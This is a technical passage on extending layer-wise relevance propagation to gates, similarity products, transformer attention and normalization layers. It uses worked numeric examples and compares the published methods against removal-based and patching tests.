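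Most of the experiments concern the positivity of the shares. The experiment with random relevance vectors multiplies them by fixed matrices, so it assumes the constant-factor form. LRP-0 and DeepLIFT show that signed relevance can prevent the convergence without any change to that form. The CLEVR replication and the composite rules fit the same explanation, but neither measures how much the modulation term varies. The earlier root-point experiment comes closer to measuring this, because it tests whether the network behaves the same way at the root as at the data point. To measure the modulation term's contribution directly, one would have to recompute the slopes for each class in a trained network, keep the shares positive, and see how much of the similarity between the heatmaps remains.

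## Relevance models for products, gates and attention

Montavon and colleagues designed the training-free model, $R_k = a_k c_k$, for networks in which every $a_k$ comes from a ReLU. Many other networks also multiply activations together, or divide an activation by a quantity that depends on the rest of the layer. The resulting $a_k$ isn't linear in its inputs, so holding $c_k$ constant no longer makes the relevance easy to decompose, and researchers have usually held another quantity constant as well.

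### A gate times a signal

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads a sequence one element at a time and carries information forward in a memory cell. Gates control what enters and leaves the cell. A gate is a neuron with a value between 0 and 1, and it multiplies another neuron, the signal:

$$a_k = a_g \, a_s$$

Samek and colleagues describe three ways to divide $R_k$ between the gate and the signal. LRP-all gives all of it to the signal, LRP-half gives half to each, and LRP-prop divides it in proportion to $a_g$ and $a_s$. All three conserve relevance, but LRP-prop can be unstable because a signal can be negative. With a gate of 0.5 and a signal of −0.4, for example, the gate receives $5R_k$ and the signal receives $-4R_k$.

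LRP-all has a derivation from a relevance model. Let $z_g$ and $z_s$ be the weighted sums that feed the two neurons, and suppose that the signal uses a tanh activation. The model is

$$\hat{R}_k = c_k \, \sigma(z_g) \tanh(z_s)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $c_k$ is constant. A sigmoid never reaches zero, so every root has $z_s = 0$, and the nearest one leaves $z_g$ unchanged. The first-order terms there are 0 for the gate and $c_k \, \sigma(z_g) \, z_s$ for the signal. The gate therefore acts like a fixed connection weight. Moving the gate to another value wouldn't earn it any relevance either, because its slope contains the factor $\tanh(0) = 0$.

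The expansion is exact if the signal is a ReLU neuron. For tanh, the first-order term is too large by about 1% at $z_s = 0.2$ and 31% at $z_s = 1$, and it is more than twice the true value at $z_s = 2$. This error doesn't affect how relevance is divided at this step, because LRP-all gives the whole of $R_k$ to the signal.

Ignoring what the gate depends on can do more harm. Suppose one word sets the gate to 0.9, which would otherwise be 0.1, and another word produces a signal of 2. The output is 1.8, and LRP-all assigns all of it to the second word, even though removing the first word would lower the output by 1.6.

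Samek and colleagues report that LRP-all clearly outperformed the other two rules on standard LSTMs, both in simulations and on language data, although other rules could be preferable for customised LSTMs. They also used LRP-all on a network that answers questions about pictures. For counting questions, the words most often ranked among the three most relevant were "what", "how" and "many" with LRP-all, and "things", "objects" and "the" with gradient times input. These results support using LRP-all, but they don't show that gates stay constant when the input changes.

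### Pairs of activations

It is harder to justify holding one factor constant in a similarity score, where both factors have the same role. Such a score compares two images by multiplying their features:

$$y = \sum_m a_m a'_m$$

Here $a$ belongs to one image and $a'$ to the other. In *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, Eberle and colleagues addressed this case with BiLRP, which assigns relevance to pairs of features.

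To see why a model with a single activation fails, suppose both images have the activations $(1, 1)$. One network computes $a_1 a'_1 + a_2 a'_2$ and another computes $a_1 a'_2 + a_2 a'_1$, so both scores are 2. If we hold the second image's activations constant, both functions become $a_1 + a_2$, and each feature of the first image receives a relevance of 1. The explanations are identical, although one network matches each feature with itself and the other matches it with the other feature.

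The single-activation model also gives the wrong amounts when both images change. Halving all the activations divides the score by four, but a model that holds one image's activations fixed predicts half the original score. If both sides vary, a first-order expansion at the origin still leaves the whole score in the residual, as it did for $f(x, y) = xy$, so the relevance has to come from a second-order term.

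BiLRP therefore uses the relevance model

$$\hat{R}_{kk'} = a_k \, a'_{k'} \, c_{kk'}$$

with $c_{kk'}$ held constant. The model is linear in each image's activations as long as the other's stay fixed. If both neurons are active and have no biases, we can write each as a weighted sum and multiply out the product, which gives one term for every pair of lower neurons. Dividing $R_{kk'}$ in proportion to these terms gives

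$$R_{jj'} = \sum_{k, k'} \frac{a_j w_{jk} \; a'_{j'} w_{j'k'}}{\big(\sum_{i} a_{i} w_{ik}\big)\big(\sum_{i'} a'_{i'} w_{i'k'}\big)} R_{kk'}$$

where $i$ and $i'$ run over the same layers as $j$ and $j'$. We can also use the modified weights of the gamma rule here. In the example, the first network gives a relevance of 1 to each of the pairs $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 2)$, while the second gives it to $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 1)$.

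Each share is a product of two ordinary LRP shares, one per image. The relevance of a pair of pixels is therefore the sum, over the features $m$, of one pixel's LRP relevance for $a_m$ times the other's for $a'_m$. This keeps the computation manageable, but errors in the two relevances compound. If treating the modulation terms as constant makes both relevances 10% too high, their product is 21% too high.

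### Attention with frozen weights

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, contain both kinds of product. They process a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value for each token. It multiplies a token's query by each key to get matching scores, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head's output for that token is the weighted sum of the values.

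Take one query $q$ and two tokens with keys $k_1, k_2$ and values $v_1, v_2$. (In this example, $k$ and $v$ are not the neuron index and the search direction.) All of them are single numbers:

$$s_i = q k_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2}}, \qquad o = p_1 v_1 + p_2 v_2$$

Let $q = 1$, $k_1 = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$, $k_2 = 0$, $v_1 = 4$ and $v_2 = 0$. The attention weights are then 0.75 and 0.25. The output is 3, and we set its relevance to 3 too.

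Gradient times input doesn't conserve this relevance. The first value receives $0.75 \times 4 = 3$, which is already all of the relevance. The output also has a slope of $p_1 p_2 (v_1 - v_2) = 0.75$ with respect to the first score, so the query and the first key receive another 0.82 each, bringing the total to 4.65. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) derives the general form of this error. Under a centering assumption, the excess is twice the attention-weighted covariance between the matching scores and the token vectors, multiplied by the upper-layer gradient.

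They restore conservation by treating the attention weights as constants when computing the explanation. The head then becomes a linear layer with weights $p_i$, and LRP-0 gives

$$R_{v_i} = \frac{p_i v_i}{\sum_{i'} p_{i'} v_{i'}} R_o$$

The first value receives a relevance of 3, and everything else receives 0. The query and keys can't receive any because they influence the output only through the frozen weights. This is LRP-all again, with the attention weight as the gate and the value as the signal.

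Freezing also hides the competition between tokens. If we removed the second token, the first would get all the attention and the output would rise from 3 to 4. The second token therefore lowers the output by 1, but its relevance is 0.

### The normalization denominator

Transformers also contain LayerNorm layers, which subtract the mean from a set of activations and divide by their standard deviation. Gradient times input breaks down almost completely here. Ali and colleagues show that the fraction of relevance that gets through is

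$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$, only about a hundred-thousandth remains. The reason is that doubling all the inputs doubles the standard deviation too, so the outputs hardly change.

Ali and colleagues hold the denominator constant. The remaining steps, subtracting the mean and multiplying by a fixed factor, are linear, so LRP-0 applies and the factor cancels.

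Inputs of 3 and 1 have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so the normalized values are 1 and −1. If we double the inputs, the true layer still returns 1 and −1, but the frozen layer, which holds the standard deviation at 1, returns 2 and −2. In the true layer, the two parts of the derivative along this direction are equal and opposite, so they cancel. The frozen layer drops the part that comes from the change in the standard deviation, which is why it conserves relevance better.

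Their experiments show what this buys. The sum of the explanation scores followed the output much more closely than with gradient times input, with small losses that they attribute to biases. For language tasks, they then started from a sentence of unknown tokens, restored the original tokens in order of relevance, and measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability. Higher values are better:

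| Terms held constant | SST-2 film reviews | IMDB film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None (gradient times input) | 0.847 | 0.920 |
| Attention weights | 0.855 | 0.911 |
| LayerNorm denominator | 0.907 | 0.935 |
| Both | 0.908 | 0.939 |

Most of the improvement came from the normalization layers. Freezing only the attention weights helped slightly on SST-2 and made the result worse on IMDB.

Transformers also have a nonlinearity between their ordinary linear layers, often a smooth relative of the ReLU. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations left out the redistribution of relevance through these activation layers. The usual rule now passes all of a neuron's relevance from its activation to its weighted sum $z$, which amounts to holding the ratio of activation to $z$ constant. For an active ReLU neuron, this ratio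 and the slope of the function are both 1. For the SiLU function, $z\,\sigma(z)$, they differ. The ratio is 0.73 and the slope 0.93 at $z = 1$, while the ratio is 0.27 and the slope 0.07 at $z = -1$.

Conservation has also guided the extension of LRP to other sequence models, including selective state-space models in *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024).

### Expanding the softmax

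Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, object that freezing the attention weights avoids the nonlinear part of attention instead of explaining it. Their method, AttnLRP, sends relevance through the weights to the queries and keys. Like the training-free model, it multiplies each function by a constant factor, but the function can now be a softmax.

AttnLRP starts by splitting the relevance of each product $p_i v_i$ equally between the attention weight and the value, as LRP-half does. An expansion at the actual activations would give each factor the whole product, so the rule halves both terms to avoid counting the output twice. In the example, the first value and the first attention weight each receive 1.5.

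Now we need to pass the relevance $R_{p_i}$ of the attention weights down to the scores. The relevance model is $\hat{R}_{p_i} = c_i \, p_i(s)$, where $c_i = R_{p_i}/p_i$ is constant. The softmax has the derivatives

$$\frac{\partial p_j}{\partial s_i} = p_j(\delta_{ij} - p_i)$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. If we take these slopes at the actual scores, multiply by $s_i$ and add up over $j$, the constants $c_j$ combine with $p_j$ to give the relevances again:

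$$R_{s_i} = s_i \Big(R_{p_i} - p_i \sum_j R_{p_j}\Big)$$

For the first score, this is $1.10 \times (1.5 - 0.75 \times 1.5) = 0.41$. The score is a product, so the query and the first key receive 0.21 each. The second score is zero, so it receives no relevance.

The three shares of 1.5, 0.21 and 0.21 add up to 1.91. Achtibat and colleagues assign the missing 1.09 to a bias term. They argue that a softmax should have one because the softmax returns $1/N$ for each of $N$ tokens even when all the scores are zero. Here the model is $2 p_1(s)$, which equals 1 when both scores are zero, so 1 of the missing 1.09 is this default value. The other 0.09 is the error of the linear approximation.

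A softmax output is never zero, so the model has no root and is expanded at the data point. As with ReLU neurons that have positive biases, the constant that expanding at a root would have removed stays in the bias term and isn't distributed to the inputs.

The rule also depends on quantities that don't affect the network. If we add 1 to both keys, both scores rise by 1 and the attention weights stay the same. The output is still 3, but the relevance moves:

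| | Gradient times input | Frozen attention | AttnLRP | AttnLRP, both keys raised by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First value | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Second value | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First key | 0.82 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Second key | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.19 |
| Query | 0.82 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Total | 4.65 | 3 | 1.91 | 1.91 |

Frozen attention gives the same result before and after the shift, but only because it never assigns relevance to keys.

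*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a related problem with products. Suppose a network computes $x_1 x_2 x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, so the output is 24. If it multiplies $x_1$ and $x_2$ first, the equal split assigns the inputs relevances of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies $x_2$ and $x_3$ first, the relevances are 12, 6 and 6. The function is the same in both cases, and setting any input to zero lowers the output by 24.

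They confirmed this with two small attention networks that had no softmax, used the same weights and differed only in the order of multiplication. The networks computed the same function, but their AttnLRP explanations had a correlation of only 0.79. A softmax prevents this reordering in ordinary transformers, so the experiment demonstrates a flaw in the rule more than it measures the flaw's effect in practice.

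They also describe two cases where the softmax rule should go wrong. When all the scores are equal, the uniform weights are only a default, yet relevance passes through them as if they were evidence. When the scores are large but similar, the weights again look nearly uniform, and the slopes at the data point are poor predictors of what would happen if a token were removed.

The slopes are also uninformative in the opposite case. If the first score in our example were 5, its attention weight would be 0.993 and its slope would be close to zero. The first score would receive only 0.07 of the output of 3.97, although setting it to zero would cut the output to 2.

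### Tests against removal

You et al. tested these choices by comparing the resulting explanations with leave-one-out scores. They masked each token in turn and measured the change in the output of BERT, a 12-layer language model fine-tuned to classify film reviews. On the SST reviews, the average correlation with these changes was 0.52 for frozen attention and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On the longer IMDB reviews, the averages were 0.26 and 0.25.

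Freezing attention helped most in the middle and later layers, while AttnLRP's treatment of products could be more useful in the early ones. You et al. conclude that the softmax rule is a major source of error. But freezing attention also removes the equal split of relevance between weights and values, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the softmax rule.

Our example suggests why ignoring the keys gives better predictions. If we set the first token's key and value to zero together, the output falls from 3 to 0, and frozen attention predicts this fall exactly. With the value at zero, it no longer matters how much attention the token gets. Gradient times input counts the effects of both the key and the value, and predicts a fall of 3.82. Leave-one-out removes whole tokens, so it may favour methods that follow the values.

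Removing many tokens in sequence gave a different ranking. If an explanation is good, the output falls quickly when the most relevant tokens are removed first and slowly when the least relevant are removed first. On SST, AttnLRP did slightly better than frozen attention, with a difference between the two curves of 0.83 compared with 0.79. The leave-one-out scores reached only 0.78 on SST. On IMDB they reached 3.14, compared with 6.36 for AttnLRP and 6.75 for frozen attention. The effect of removing one token is therefore a poor predictor of the effect of removing many.

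Lee, Smith-Halverson and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, used the same kind of test for DynamicLRP. This is an implementation that applies LRP rules to elementary operations such as addition and matrix multiplication, so that it doesn't need a separate version for each type of network. It again assumes that relevance is proportional to activation. These are the areas between the two removal curves, where higher is better:

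| Network and data | DynamicLRP | Specialised LRP |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ImageNette images | 1.77 | 1.69 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 images | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, IMDB reviews | 3.18 | 3.73 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Wikipedia text | 2.59 | 3.16 |

AttnLRP, the specialised version for the transformers, did better than DynamicLRP on both language tasks. Lee and colleagues attribute this to AttnLRP's sharper peaks, which they argue are favoured by tests based on ranking. DynamicLRP spreads relevance over more tokens. On a question-answering task with BERT, DynamicLRP's top token fell inside the correct answer in 57.9% of cases, compared with 51.7% for AttnLRP. They caution that this measure also depends on how well the network answers.

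The rule for addition may contribute to the difference. DynamicLRP divides the relevance of $a + b$ in proportion to $|a|$ and $|b|$. For 3 and −1, the shares are 75% and 25%, although the second term lowers the sum. LRP-0 would give them 150% and −50%. Transformers add the input of each block to its output, so this rule applies throughout the network. Lee and colleagues did not test the rule's effect separately.

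None of these scores tests the relevance model directly. The removal curves depend only on the order of the tokens, and many different sets of relevances produce the same order. Both columns of the table come from methods that hold factors constant, so comparing them can't show whether factors should be held constant. The leave-one-out correlations are somewhat more informative because they use the sizes of the effects, but they combine the errors of all the layers.

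### Tests on individual components

In activation patching, we intervene inside the network by replacing one component's activation with its value from another input. We then rerun the rest of the network and record the change in the output. This takes a separate run for every component. A faster approximation multiplies the change in activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. Relevance patching (RelP), which Jafari and colleagues proposed in 2025, replaces that gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). They present it as a faithful and efficient way to find circuits, the groups of components in a language model that carry out a particular task.

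The coefficient is a modulation term, $R/a$, and the prediction is accurate only if this term stays roughly constant while the activation moves to its new value. A comparison with activation patching therefore tests the assumption itself. In the two-token example, we can do the comparison by hand:

| Set to zero | Actual change in output | Frozen attention | AttnLRP | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
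| First value | −3 | −3 | −1.5 | −3 |
| First key | −1 | 0 | −0.21 | −0.82 |
| Query | −1 | 0 | −0.21 | −0.82 |

Frozen attention measures the effects of values exactly but misses those of queries and keys. AttnLRP detects the queries and keys but underestimates every effect, partly because it halves the relevance of each product. The gradient does best here, but noise in the gradient can reverse this ranking in a deep network, so the methods have to be compared on real models.

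A high correlation with activation patching would show that the coefficients work for the components and changes tested, but not that relevance is divided correctly in the layers below. Correlation is also unaffected by errors that scale every prediction equally. Results for values or whole layers wouldn't apply to queries and keys, where frozen attention fails by construction.

Achtibat and colleagues also intervened on individual neurons. For the prompt "Ice bears live in the", they used AttnLRP to find relevant neurons in a language model. By disabling one neuron and activating others, they changed the next word from "Arctic" to "Desert" or "Candy Store". The experiment shows that AttnLRP can find neurons that matter, but it doesn't test whether their relevance scores are the right size.

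Later work has used the coefficients for other purposes. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) computes gradient times input with modified slopes for attention and normalization layers, then averages the absolute value over the data to estimate how strongly a forecast depends on each input. It uses this average in place of the average squared gradient and assumes that both rank the inputs in the same order, even though frozen coefficients differ from gradients by design.

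One could test frozen attention more directly by recording how far the attention weights move from the values the explanation holds constant. This would take little extra work, because each leave-one-out run already recomputes the weights. In the example, removing the second token raises the first token's weight from 0.75 to 1, which accounts for the whole change in the output.
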